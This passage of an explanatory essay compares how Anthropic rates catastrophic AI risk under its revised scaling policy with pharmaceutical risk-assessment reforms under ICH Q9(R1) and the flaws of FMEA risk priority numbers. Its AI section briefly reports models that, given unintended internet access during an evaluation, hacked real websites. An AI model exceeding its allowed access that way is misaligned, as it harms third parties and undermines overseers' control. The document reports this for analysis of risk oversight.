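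Anthropic's record is consistent with this. The company built the ASL-3 protections with great effort. It never clearly defined the next level, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that the highest security standards are not currently possible. Still, a few decisions can't show that the difficulty of building protections affected the outcome. Opus 4.6 was probably well short of replacing a researcher, and METR, using other evidence, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

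The new policy dropped the threshold that had become hard to rule out and set a higher one, the doubling of the pace of AI progress described earlier. Anthropic also no longer commits to producing the written case the old threshold required, although its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about these changes but became more positive as they studied them. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise to pause and honor it, which in its view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause in the old policy, which let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. That would have created another bad incentive, to argue that the added risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and explain why,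 which they think was best.

They also have several criticisms. Without the promise, they think Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. If Anthropic judged the danger too high in a Risk Report but defended the release, it would attract less attention than if it had broken a promise. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They add that if competition is the underlying problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also say Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

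thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, expecting evaluations based on "vibes" and arguing that a company can always produce a safety case that convinces itself if the release matters enough. The blogger does accept one point in the policy's favor. A Risk Report does not automatically block anything, so its writers have less reason to shade their conclusions. Anthropic has made candor cheaper, but a candid report now has less effect on what the company does.

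### Decisions under the new policy

Moving to a higher threshold did not solve the problem of saturated tests. *Autonomy Threat Models*, hugobowne's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's test suite was saturated for that model too, and that the company surveyed 18 people. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

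In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Webull reported that the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

The August report also introduced a test called CoBench. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2 scored 62.8%.

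The gap between Model 2's 62.8% and the 85% mark is hard to interpret, because the mark is itself a judgment and Anthropic had left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. If these made up half of the original set and Model 2 could solve them all, it would have solved about 81% of the full set (50% + 62.8% of the other 50%). The score therefore depends on which problems the testers removed as well as on the model. Filtering is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, and the score is useful for comparing models on the same problems, but it is less useful for measuring how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

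In September Anthropic published a different kind of evidence, an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. If those models overrated Claude's role, the 26% is too high. The growth since February is more reliable if the ratings were made the same way throughout, because consistently overrating Claude could not easily make a flat trend look so steep.

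The threshold concerns the pace of progress, not who leads the work, so even an accurate 26% would not show whether Claude had crossed it. Suppose a project takes 100 days and Claude takes over 26 days of the work. If Claude finished its part instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take 74 days, and the pace would rise by about 35%. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work. But the 26% may include experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, and these could speed up progress by more or less than their share of the work. The figure is best read as a warning that Claude's share is rising quickly.

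At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty". It also judged that the model remained far less capable than its human researchers and was speeding up their work in line with existing trends. METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

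The same document reports a result for a harmful manipulation threshold, which is not in the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of the model without its safety training scored within the range associated with the threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but the 2025 weapons trial was also inconclusive, and Anthropic treated that doubt as a reason to activate safeguards.

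### "Very low", "low" and no number

Besides deciding about thresholds, Anthropic rates the overall risk of each kind of catastrophe. Its assessments in 2026 used the following words.

| Document | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, February | Sabotage by AI | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Risk Report, February | Automated research | "Very low" |
| Risk Report, February | Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
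| Risk Report, February | Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
| Mythos Preview risk update | Misaligned AI | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| Risk Report, August | Misaligned AI | "Low" |
| Risk Report, August | Automated research | "Low" |

When Anthropic introduced the new policy, it said that Risk Reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but the ratings in the February report have no probabilities attached. For automated research, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. The report does give a figure when it explains that the kinds of sabotage that matter most are those that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but it does not give the baseline likelihood.

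Even the company finds it hard to use "low" and "very low" consistently, because neither term has a number or other definition that an editor could check it against. The February report calls the risk from automated research "low" in one passage and "very low" in its conclusion. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, whose summary had described the alignment risk as "low" while the main text said "very low".

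Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" in August after a series of security incidents. According to thezvi, one of the company's evaluations had given its models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents a model hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low" but it had chosen "low" because it was less certain. The rating therefore reflects both the size of the risk and the staff's confidence in their estimate, and readers can't tell from a new rating which of the two changed.

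In August, Anthropic also changed its February rating for biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had been off for the contractor chats for eleven months. When Anthropic set the original rating, it counted a safeguard that was not fully in place. Better definitions or a numerical scale would not have prevented this error.

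Readers of the same evidence can also choose different words for the risk. thezvi was inclined to call the August risk from misaligned AI "medium" where Anthropic called it "low", and pointed out that none of these terms has a strict definition. They may disagree about how large the risk is or only about which word describes it.

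## What did the pharmaceutical industry change to make risk assessments less subjective?

Drug makers have struggled with loosely defined risk ratings for much longer than AI developers have. Since 2005 they have assessed risks to the quality of medicines under Q9, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry associations agree on technical standards. In January 2023 ICH published a revision, Q9(R1), partly because companies' ratings still depended too much on opinion.

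Under the original guideline's two principles, companies should base their assessments on scientific knowledge and the protection of patients, and match the effort, formality and documentation to the level of risk. *QRM, Knowledge Management, and the Importance of ICH Q9(R1)* (2024), a peer-reviewed retrospective on the guideline, describes how European regulators later built risk assessment into almost every part of their manufacturing rules. A bad rating could then affect how a factory chose its suppliers, tested its equipment or dealt with a failed batch.

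### Why ICH reopened the guideline

Inspectors kept finding ratings that a company's own records contradicted. Some companies rated suppliers as low risk despite recurring quality problems. Others rated recurring defects in a starting material as minor, although they had rejected those deliveries for critical defects. Teams described failures as easy to detect when the factory had no way to detect them, or as unlikely when it had no preventive measures and no data.

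*Evolving Quality Risk Management* (International Pharmaceutical Industry, 2026) summarizes a podcast interview with Kevin O'Donnell, an inspector at Ireland's Health Products Regulatory Authority who led the revision. He said that in the meetings behind such ratings, he had seen teams estimate probabilities by brainstorming, with very little data and little thought for their own biases. They also tended toward conclusions they had reached beforehand. This is harder to fix than guesswork, which better data can reduce, because a team that has already decided a supplier is safe can usually find some data to support that conclusion.

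The discovery of nitrosamines, a group of probable human carcinogens, in medicines exposed a different weakness. In June 2018 a manufacturer of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, reported that its product contained the nitrosamine NDMA. The European Medicines Agency's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) explains how NDMA can form. Manufacturers used sodium nitrite to destroy leftover azide, a reactive ingredient. The solvent could break down into dimethylamine, which can react with nitrite to form NDMA.

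Regulators then found nitrosamines in related blood-pressure drugs, known as sartans. In 2020 they suspended every ranitidine medicine in the EU because ranitidine seemed to form NDMA as it aged. They also told companies to check all their chemically synthesized medicines, and later their biological ones. The danger to patients was very low at the levels found, but many risk assessments had missed the impurity. In a press release on the episode's lessons, EMA noted that nobody had previously recognized nitrosamines as a potential impurity in sartans.

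So the assessors had never scored nitrosamines at all, rather than scoring them too low. Once chemists knew what to look for, regulators could set a numerical limit, which is that nitrosamines in a medicine should generally add no more than one in 100,000 to a patient's lifetime risk of cancer. O'Donnell concludes that scoring cannot correct the error when a team overlooks a hazard.

The Irish regulator took its concerns to the European Medicines Agency, which backed a formal proposal to revise Q9. ICH set out to fix four problems: highly subjective assessments, confusion about formality, unclear decision-making, and too little attention to drug shortages. The US Food and Drug Administration (2023) listed the same four problems when it adopted the revision that May.

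### Where opinion gets in

In its revised guideline, ICH attributes subjectivity to differences in how people assess risks and perceive the same hazards and harms, to badly defined risk questions, and to tools with badly designed scoring scales.

*Beyond “Knowing Is Half the Battle”*, a post on a pharmaceutical quality blog, suggests replacing a general question about risks to product quality with a much narrower one. A team might ask what could cause a particular product to fail its dissolution test in the next six months, given the last three years of data. (The test measures how a tablet dissolves.) Two people who answer the general question may disagree only because one is thinking about contamination and the other about late deliveries. The narrow question prevents this, although people answering it may well miss a hazard that it excludes.

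ICH also renamed the first step of an assessment from "risk identification" to "hazard identification". Teams should list the hazards before they rate any risks. The change had practical importance after nitrosamine impurities were found in medicines.

The European Medicines Agency's version makes decision makers responsible for ensuring that subjectivity is "managed and minimized". Everyone else involved should anticipate and address it. Because the duty falls on the people with authority to act on an assessment, a manager who accepts an unsupported rating can't simply blame the team that wrote it.

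But the duty to minimize subjectivity is loosely worded. The guideline's section on subjectivity is four short paragraphs long, and ICH did not intend the revision to go beyond existing regulatory requirements. The guideline sets no limit on how far two assessors may disagree and does not require companies to measure how far they do. An inspector can object to a rating without evidence, but would have trouble showing that a company had failed to minimize subjectivity in general.

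### How formal an assessment should be

Companies had particular trouble matching formality to risk because the 2005 text never clearly defined formality. It implied that an assessment became formal when a team used a recognized tool, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways a process can fail and rates each one. In 2016 and 2017, 80 staff from 50 companies attended workshops in Ireland to develop a clearer definition. *Understanding the Concept of Formality in Quality Risk Management* (O'Donnell, Tobin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the participants' list of keywords was sometimes contradictory and generally hard to interpret. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Navigating the Formality Spectrum in ICH Q9(R1)* reports that only 22% of respondents to a survey understood the concepts well.

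O'Donnell and colleagues think the confusion probably led some teams to bring too little scientific rigor to complex questions, and others to put fairly simple manufacturing problems through needlessly elaborate assessments. At a conference in 2025, Kevin O'Donnell gave the example of a product that had started to fail its stability tests after its packaging changed. He questioned whether anyone needed to assess the probability of a failure that had already happened.

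Q9(R1) treats formality as a continuum. Teams should be more formal when they know little about the hazard, the decision is important, or the process is complex. At the formal end, they carry out every stage explicitly, use recognized tools, write a separate report, and involve people from several departments and perhaps an experienced facilitator. At the informal end, they can handle the risk within an existing procedure. Companies that already understand a risk well may also settle some decisions in advance with a rule. They should not use limited resources to justify a less formal assessment.

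Uncertainty is an important item on this list because matching effort to risk alone is circular. A team has to know how large a risk is before it can decide how carefully to assess it. A team that wrongly believes a risk is small will assess it briefly and may never discover the mistake. Under the revised guideline, not knowing enough about a risk is a reason to do more work. This helps only if the team realizes how little it knows, and the sartan manufacturers did not know they were missing anything. ICH also provides no measure of uncertainty, importance or complexity, so deciding how careful an assessment should be is still subjective.

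### Better scales and written reasons

The guideline covers what companies should do, but most of the practical advice is in training slides that ICH issued in October 2023. ICH's *Subjectivity in Quality Risk Management* advises teams to write detailed criteria for every score on a scale. The criteria for severity should describe the effect on the product, its availability or the patient. Those for frequency should use numbers where possible, with real incidents as examples.

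Suppose a factory makes 500 batches a year and rates the likelihood of a failure on a scale that includes the word "rare". One engineer might take "rare" to mean once a year, or one batch in 500, while another takes it to mean once in ten years, or one in 5,000. They could both choose "rare" while their estimates differ tenfold, or choose different words for the same estimate. Defining each word numerically removes this confusion, though the two may still disagree about how often the failure will happen.

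ICH also suggests including a space on the form to record the reason for each score, with references to the supporting studies or data. A later reviewer can then check the reason. People can still easily choose a score first and find arguments for it afterward, but someone who has to name a source for "improbable" will at least notice if there isn't one.

When there is significant uncertainty, ICH advises teams to give a higher rating, look for more data, and review the rating when they have it. For example, a factory might test six batches for an impurity and find none. If a third of all batches contained it, six clean results in a row would still happen about 9% of the time ((2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09), so the tests are weak grounds for a low rating and a higher one is sensible.

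Raising a score to account for uncertainty makes the rating harder to interpret. If a team gives an impurity a 4 out of 5 because it doesn't know how often the impurity occurs, that impurity may have the same score as one known to occur in many batches, even though the first calls for more testing and the second for a change to the process. Anthropic's August 2026 rating for misaligned AI has the same ambiguity. A team can avoid this by recording its best estimate and its uncertainty separately. ICH partly addresses the problem by asking teams to document their assumptions and gaps in knowledge.

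### Who is in the room

The ICH training recommends drawing the team that gives the ratings from several departments and sending its members the risk question, a map of the process and the available data before they meet. A facilitator should make sure everybody speaks, ask how strong the evidence is for each proposed rating, and explain how the team will deal with bias. Members can vote anonymously or discuss ideas without knowing who suggested them, so a junior employee can safely disagree with a manager.

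The slides are inconsistent about how far to trust experts. One says the literature generally shows experts to be less affected by bias than other people, while another says experts may be biased too. The second is the safer assumption for a facilitator, who can ask an expert for evidence without having to decide whether the expert is biased.

The most distinctive recommendation is a procedure called "Working Together, Alone", in which the team alternates between private work and meetings:

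1. After an introductory meeting, each member works alone to list the hazards relevant to the risk question.
2. The team meets, discusses the lists, looks for patterns and decides which hazards to assess further.
3. Each member works alone again. They first consider which controls are already in place for each hazard, and then estimate its likelihood and severity.
4. The team meets to compare the estimates and the data behind them, and assesses the risks together.
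5. The team decides what further controls it needs, separating and meeting again if necessary.

The procedure came from ERA Sciences, an Irish consultancy, and draws on a method for running product-design workshops. *Why Pharma Risk Assessments Should Include 'Working Together Alone'* (O'Connor, 2025), written by a director of the consultancy, describes the problems the procedure is meant to prevent. In one scenario, a team agrees that a new cloud-based system is low risk because its vendor has a good reputation. A junior analyst has noticed that the system's audit trail is inadequate but keeps quiet because everyone else seems to agree, and a regulator later cites the company for the audit trail.

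Working alone should help most with finding hazards. If four people each have an independent 40% chance of thinking of a hazard, there is an 87% chance that at least one will list it (1 − 0.6⁴). If they all follow the first speaker's line of thought, the chance may be little better than 40%. The benefit disappears when everyone has the same gap in their knowledge. Four sartan chemists working separately could all have missed nitrosamines if none had learned to look for them, which is a good reason to include people with different training.

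Private estimates also preserve disagreement that a discussion might hide. Tom could still talk Ruth out of her 4% estimate for the attack on the water supply at the fourth step, but if the company kept her notes, it would have a record of her original estimate. Formal elicitation methods specify how to combine several estimates into one, but ICH does not, so a senior member may still win the argument. O'Connor presents no data on whether teams that use the procedure find more hazards or give better ratings.

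### Recording the controls first

Kevin O'Donnell's preferred remedy is to add columns to the form in which teams must name the controls that support each rating, according to Ava O'Donnell's report from the conference where he spoke, *Critical Deficiencies Undermine QRM Effectiveness* (2025). A control is anything the factory does to prevent a problem, limit its effects or catch it in time. In a 2016 article, Kevin O'Donnell and James Vesper advised teams to document the existing controls before assigning any ratings.

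In June 2023, a medicine was recalled in Ireland after 70 mg capsules were found in a pack that should have held 30 mg capsules. A team assessing this kind of mix-up might fill in the form as follows.

| Rating | What the team records first | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Controls that prevent the mix-up | Staff clear the packing line between strengths; 2 failed checks in the last 200 changes |
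| Severity | Controls that limit the harm | None |
| Detection | Controls that catch it before release | A camera checks the capsules; nobody has validated it yet |

The team now has to consider these facts when it chooses its ratings. It can't reasonably call the mix-up easy to detect, because ICH tells teams not to take credit for controls that are not well established. It can base its initial probability estimate on the record of two failures in 200. The factory can also see from the form that its next step is to validate the camera. This addresses inspectors' complaints about unsupported ratings, since anyone who reads the form will notice an empty box beside "highly detectable".

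Risk assessments need to consider how well controls work as well as list them. Graham Carroll, a senior inspector at the British medicines regulator, told the same conference that some companies rate a risk as medium if they have two ways of detecting a problem and low if they have three. Three independent checks that each catch half of all mix-ups would let through 12.5%. A single check that catches 99% would let through 1%, but these companies would rate the risk higher.

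The same distinction applies to Anthropic's biological weapons filters, which the company counted as a safeguard while they were off for contractors' chats. A column for recent evidence that the filters were running might have exposed this, but a column for listing safeguards would not have, because the staff would have written "filters".

A team still has to judge how far its controls reduce the risk, and the form can't help with hazards that nobody has thought of. But it makes the discussion more specific. Instead of debating whether a failure is a 2 or a 3, which may lead to little but repetition, people can discuss whether a camera works and test it.

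### An undefined word

Despite this advice, ICH never defined subjectivity. In *Shining a Light on the Long Shadow of Subjectivity in Quality*, Ziaie, Greene and Lipa (2024) found ten uses of the word in the revised guideline and none in the original, but no definition in either. They worry that companies will understand it inconsistently.

Companies and industry bodies had asked ICH to say more about subjectivity and scoring. EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2022) shows that the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) asked for a definition of subjectivity. AstraZeneca wanted the term explained "at length", and the ECA Foundation, another industry body, wanted it explained at the start of the document. EFPIA, which represents drug companies in Europe, pointed out that the guideline had very little on scoring, although companies' homemade scoring models could cause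 problems. ICH put its advice on scales in the training material and did not add the definition.

The omission matters when a company tries to measure its progress. If subjectivity means that a rating depends on who gives it, the company can ask two teams to rate the same risk and compare their answers. If it means a lack of evidence, the company can count how many ratings have data behind them. Teams can agree without having good evidence, so a company could improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Because the guideline covers both meanings, the company could still report that it had reduced subjectivity.

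### Knowing about bias

ICH wants team members to know about common biases and suggests that facilitators explain them at meetings. Valerie Mulholland, a consultant whose research contributed to the training material, doubts that this does much good alone. The blog post *Beyond “Knowing Is Half the Battle”* quotes her as saying that awareness of a bias "does little to prevent it from influencing our decisions". She calls the belief that awareness does prevent this the GI Joe bias, after a cartoon that told children that knowing is half the battle. The Yale psychologist Santos makes the same argument in the lecture *Cognitive Biases*.

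Mulholland also observes that facilitators are often better at spotting biases in other people than in themselves, so an hour of training may make team members more alert to their colleagues' errors without making them less confident in their own judgment. The blog post recommends changing the procedure instead, for example by appointing someone to argue against the emerging conclusion or having outsiders review important decisions.

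This criticism is fair for the slides on awareness, but much of the training does change the procedure. Someone who works alone can't copy the first speaker's estimate, whether or not they have heard of anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information). Anonymous votes and forms with a field for controls don't depend on awareness of bias either. If a company has time for only part of the program, these changes look like a better choice than a lecture on bias, although nobody seems to have compared them in a drug factory.

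### When every risk is green

Some companies list their risks in a register and color each entry red, amber or green. Kevin O'Donnell warns that people will stop reporting problems openly if managers discourage high-risk findings or quietly prefer an all-green register. *QRM, Knowledge Management, and the Importance of ICH Q9(R1)* similarly notes that highly subjective assessments often conclude that all risks are adequately controlled.

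The techniques described above offer limited protection against a team that wants a particular result. Suppose a red entry means that the team must delay a product and explain the delay to senior managers, while a green entry requires no further action. The team can choose a narrow risk question, count a weak control as a strong one, or leave an awkward hazard off the list, and still fill in every box. A private vote helps if one person is pressuring the others, but much less if everyone wants the same result.

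ICH makes decision makers responsible for minimizing subjectivity, but they may also be the people who gain most from a register that rates risks green (low). O'Donnell's answer is a culture in which companies do not penalize staff for reporting serious risks. That is surely right, but it is hard for an inspector to check. An inspector could look at whether a company's registers ever contain red (high) ratings, and at what happened to the staff who entered them.

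### Has it worked?

In the 2020 paper proposing the revision, ICH predicted that less subjective assessments "should lead to fewer quality defects" and could reduce costs, according to Ziaie, Greene and Lipa. There appears to be no published study that tests this prediction or measures whether assessors agree more than they did before. The evidence so far consists mainly of polls, surveys and the opinions of people close to the work.

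ISPE polled the audience at its European conference in 2025, two years after the revision. When asked how their companies were applying it, people most often said that they had no formal process and were "updating organically", or that head office was driving the work. They voted changing to a proactive mindset about managing risks the biggest obstacle, with 33 votes. Most agreed that subjectivity could be a significant problem, but according to Ava O'Donnell, many seemed not to know how to reduce it in practice. Over half said their companies were implementing the guidance on formality.

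These results are only a rough guide. The published account does not give the total number of voters, so the 33 votes can't be turned into a percentage. People who attend a session on Q9(R1) are also likely to be more interested in it than their colleagues. Even so, if many of them lacked practical methods, the rest of the industry is unlikely to be much better equipped.

In a 2021 survey by Technological University Dublin, also presented at the conference, 96% of respondents agreed that risk management and knowledge management were highly interdependent, but only 4% said that their organizations deliberately integrated the two. Knowledge management means collecting what an organization knows and getting it to the people who need it. If the data on a supplier's past failures are in another department's files, a team may rate the supplier from memory. The survey predates the revision, so it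 describes the problem the revision was meant to solve and can't show whether the revision helped.

Figures on defective medicines have the same limitation. Reports of quality defects to the Irish regulator rose eightfold between 2002 and 2021 according to *QRM, Knowledge Management, and the Importance of ICH Q9(R1)*, and more than tenfold according to Ziaie, Greene and Lipa, while recalls only doubled. Companies had become more willing to report defects, and products and supply chains had become more complicated, so the rise does not show that risk assessment was getting worse, though it does suggest that sixteen years of the original guideline had not obviously improved it. Drug shortages in Britain kept growing after the revision, from 1,608 medicines to nearly 2,000 in the year before the conference, but they have many causes besides poor risk assessment.

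In 2026 Kevin O'Donnell was cautiously optimistic. International Pharmaceutical Industry reports that he saw persistent weaknesses, thought companies might be worst at rechecking their old assessments, and expected the coming years to be spent putting the revision into practice. He wants the industry to borrow from nuclear power and aerospace, which have long estimated the probability of failures numerically. ICH has since added slides on such methods to its training, according to *ICH Q9 Training Package updated*. O'Donnell has seen many more assessments than most people, but he also led the revision, and his impressions can't replace a comparison of assessments from before and after it.

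He has proposed that companies measure their own progress by calculating what share of the process changes they made in a year had measurably reduced risk. They could then perhaps show regulators that 90% had. But a company that measured the reduction with its own risk ratings could reach 90% by giving the same risks lower scores the second time. Failed batches and customer complaints would be better measures, at least for problems that happen often enough to count.

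Agreement would be easier to test. A company could give the same written case to twenty small teams, ask half to use the old form and half to record the controls first, and compare how much the ratings varied within each group. For common failures, it could also check the ratings against its production records to see which group was more accurate. Drug makers already have the staff and much of the data for such a trial.

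## Why do risk priority numbers mislead?

Drug makers often multiply their ratings for severity, probability and detection to get a single score, the risk priority number (RPN). They took this method from engineering, where critics have pointed out its faults for at least 25 years. Better teams and forms can improve the ratings, but they can't fix the problems caused by multiplying them.

### From a list of failures to a number

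The risk priority number (RPN) comes near the end of a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Flaig, 2015) traces FMEA to a 1949 American military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022).

A team lists the ways a product or process could fail. For each failure, it writes down the effect, the cause, and whatever already prevents or catches the problem. It then gives three ratings from 1 to 10. A severity of 10 means a safety hazard, an occurrence of 10 means that failure is almost certain, and a detection rating of 10 means that no known technique would catch it. The team multiplies the three and works on the highest scores first:

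RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

*A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) uses a textbook example, the motor of a cooling fan.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor mounted at the wrong angle | 6 | 6 | 3 | 108 |
| Fan vibrates | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Motor burns out | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Motor mounted off-center | 7 | 2 | 3 | 42 |

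The most severe failure comes last. (The ratings are also inconsistent. A burned-out motor and an off-center one can both stop the cooling, but one has a severity of 5 and the other 7.)

### The order depends on the labels

The ratings are ordinal, so relabeling the categories can change a ranking based on products, just as it can change one based on averages.

Suppose a team rates failures only on severity and occurrence, each from 1 to 3, and multiplies the two ratings. Failure A has a severity of 3 and an occurrence of 1, so it scores 3. Failure B has a 2 for both, so it scores 4 and the team works on it first. If the team had labeled the top severity 5 instead of 3, A would score 5 and come first, even though the team's judgment of both failures would be the same.

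The ranking of the fan's failures can change in the same way. If we relabel a detection rating of 4 as 5, and move every higher label up by one, the vibration scores 125 and overtakes the wrongly angled motor, which scores 108. No failure in the table is rated at least as high as another on all three scales, so we could reverse any pair by stretching one of the scales. Every position in the ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice about how to space the labels.

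The ratings are often spaced very unevenly. In rating tables from the consultancy Quality-One, an occurrence rating of 5 means 2 failures per thousand items and a 10 means at least 100 per thousand. The RPN doubles when the rating goes from 5 to 10, where failures become at least fifty times as common, and also when it goes from 1 to 2, where they become at least ten times as common.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, calls the RPN "nonsense squared" because calculating it takes two multiplications, neither of which makes sense for ordinal ratings. Velleman and Wilkinson consider a ban on such arithmetic too strict, but someone who agrees with them can still distrust a ranking as fragile as the fan's.

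### Gaps and ties

Multiplying three ratings from 1 to 10 gives only 120 different RPNs from 1,000 possible combinations. The highest are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720. Lower scores have gaps too. For example, no combination gives 17, because it is a prime number larger than 10. In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005), Bowles listed these gaps among the method's serious flaws, along with duplicate scores for very different failures and uneven sensitivity to small changes.

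The possible scores also bunch at the low end. When Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings, nearly half had an RPN below 100. Wheeler notes that a score of 360 sounds moderate on a scale up to 1,000 but is higher than the scores of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations.

Fifteen combinations share that score of 360. One is a sudden safety hazard that affects about one vehicle in three and has a moderately high chance of being caught during design (10 × 9 × 4). Another is a fit-and-finish flaw that affects just as many vehicles and can't be caught during design (4 × 9 × 10).

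An article in Quality Digest (2020) compares a defect that can kill the customer (severity 10 × occurrence 8 × detection 3) with one that causes only minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10). Both score 240. On Quality-One's scale, an occurrence of 8 means 20 failures per thousand items. Suppose inspectors catch 99% of the deadly defects and none of the annoying ones. For every 5,000 items, one deadly defect and 100 annoying ones would reach customers, and these outcomes would have equal RPNs. If better inspection lowered the deadly defect's detection rating to 2, its score would fall to 160, well below the annoying defect's.

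Risk priority numbers mislead partly because a point of severity and a point of detection have the same effect on the score, even though the two scales measure very different things. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions whether a hazard is less severe just because someone can detect it. Detection doesn't make a hazard less severe, but it can reduce the risk if someone acts on it in time, so it makes sense to count detection as part of the probability of harm.

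A risk priority number can count the same improvement in detection twice. Flaig points out that a team's estimate of how often a failure occurs depends on how well it detects failures. Suppose a new inspection justifies halving the detection rating of a failure rated 8 × 6 × 6, which lowers its risk priority number from 288 to 144. If the team also halves the occurrence rating because fewer defects now reach customers, it will get 72 and credit the same inspection twice.

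### Drawing a line at 50

Many companies act on a risk only if its RPN exceeds a cut-off. Kevin O'Donnell, the Irish inspector, thinks this is unwise. He told the podcast summarized by International Pharmaceutical Industry that scores of 48 and 52, on either side of a cut-off of 50, do not differ meaningfully. At the 2025 conference that Ava O'Donnell reported on, he asked how different 58 really is from 62 if the cut-off is 60. In many companies, the team would have to reduce a risk scored 62 but would not have to act on one scored 58.

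A team multiplying ratings from 1 to 10 could never get 52, 58 or 62, because each has a prime factor above 10. His point still holds, because raising one rating by a single point can change the product from 48 to 54 (8 × 3 × 2 to 9 × 3 × 2) or from 56 to 63 (7 × 8 × 1 to 7 × 9 × 1).

Ratings are rarely accurate to a single step, and multiplication compounds the errors. If a team gives a failure three 5s, its RPN is 125. If each rating could be one step too high or too low, the score could be anything from 64 to 216. With a cut-off of 100, the team's decision may then depend on chance. (An AI test with a cut-off, such as the 0.6 that Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly exceeded, can raise the same difficulty.)

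A cut-off also lets people see which rating will save them work. An FMEA textbook that Barsalou cites recommends acting on scores of 100 or more, so the vibrating fan, at exactly 100, just qualifies. Its occurrence rating of 5 means an "occasional" number of failures, and a 4 means "few". If the team chooses "few" instead, the score falls to 80, which is below the cut-off, so the team doesn't have to act. A team that wants every entry in the risk register to be green can therefore lower the score without lying, and a reviewer would struggle to show that the team was wrong.

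A severe failure can still get a low risk priority number. A hazardous failure with a severity of 10 and a very high occurrence of 9 scores only 90 if the team gives it a detection rating of 1. Graham Carroll, the British inspector, said at the conference that most risks below a company's cut-off remain unaddressed.

Two cut-off rules can also classify the same failure differently. Durivage's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* gives example tables with ratings from 1 to 5. A failure rated 4 × 3 × 3 scores 36, which is "undesirable" in the RPN table but "unacceptable" in a second table based only on severity and occurrence. Durivage concludes that a company using RPNs has to consult both. With a detection rating of 1, the same failure would score 12, which is "low" in the RPN table, but it would still be unacceptable in the other.

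American carmakers have long known about these problems. AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), the manual that Chrysler, Ford and General Motors wrote for their suppliers, advised against using cut-offs or relying mainly on RPNs to assess risk. Quality-One also states in its tables that no RPN makes action mandatory or excuses a team from it. Barsalou reports that some customers still require suppliers to bring every RPN below a set value.

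Kevin O'Donnell recommends looking at relative priority and clusters of risks instead of a strict cut-off. But clusters can be hard to interpret because some gaps between scores come from the multiplication. For example, no score can fall between 810 and 900, however the risks are distributed.

### Putting severity first

Wheeler suggests a simple alternative to multiplying the ratings. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5, writes the ratings in that order as a three-digit code, and sorts the codes from highest to lowest. All 125 combinations get different codes, and relabeling the categories can't change how the combinations rank, as long as the new labels keep the categories in the same order.

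The method also works with the fan's ratings, since none of them is a 10. The codes are 723, 663, 554 and 525, so the off-center motor moves from last place to first.

The drawback of this repair is that no occurrence or detection score can make up for one step of severity. A failure coded 511 is very unlikely and easy to catch, but it ranks above one coded 455, which is one step less severe, very likely and hard to catch. That ranking is defensible if a 5 means death and a 4 means an unhappy customer, but not if the two grades are close. A reader of Wheeler's article raised a similar objection, asking whether 799 or 811 was the higher risk. Another reader sorts failures into three broad severity classes and uses the RPN only within each class, which avoids the worst reversals but goes back to multiplying the scores.

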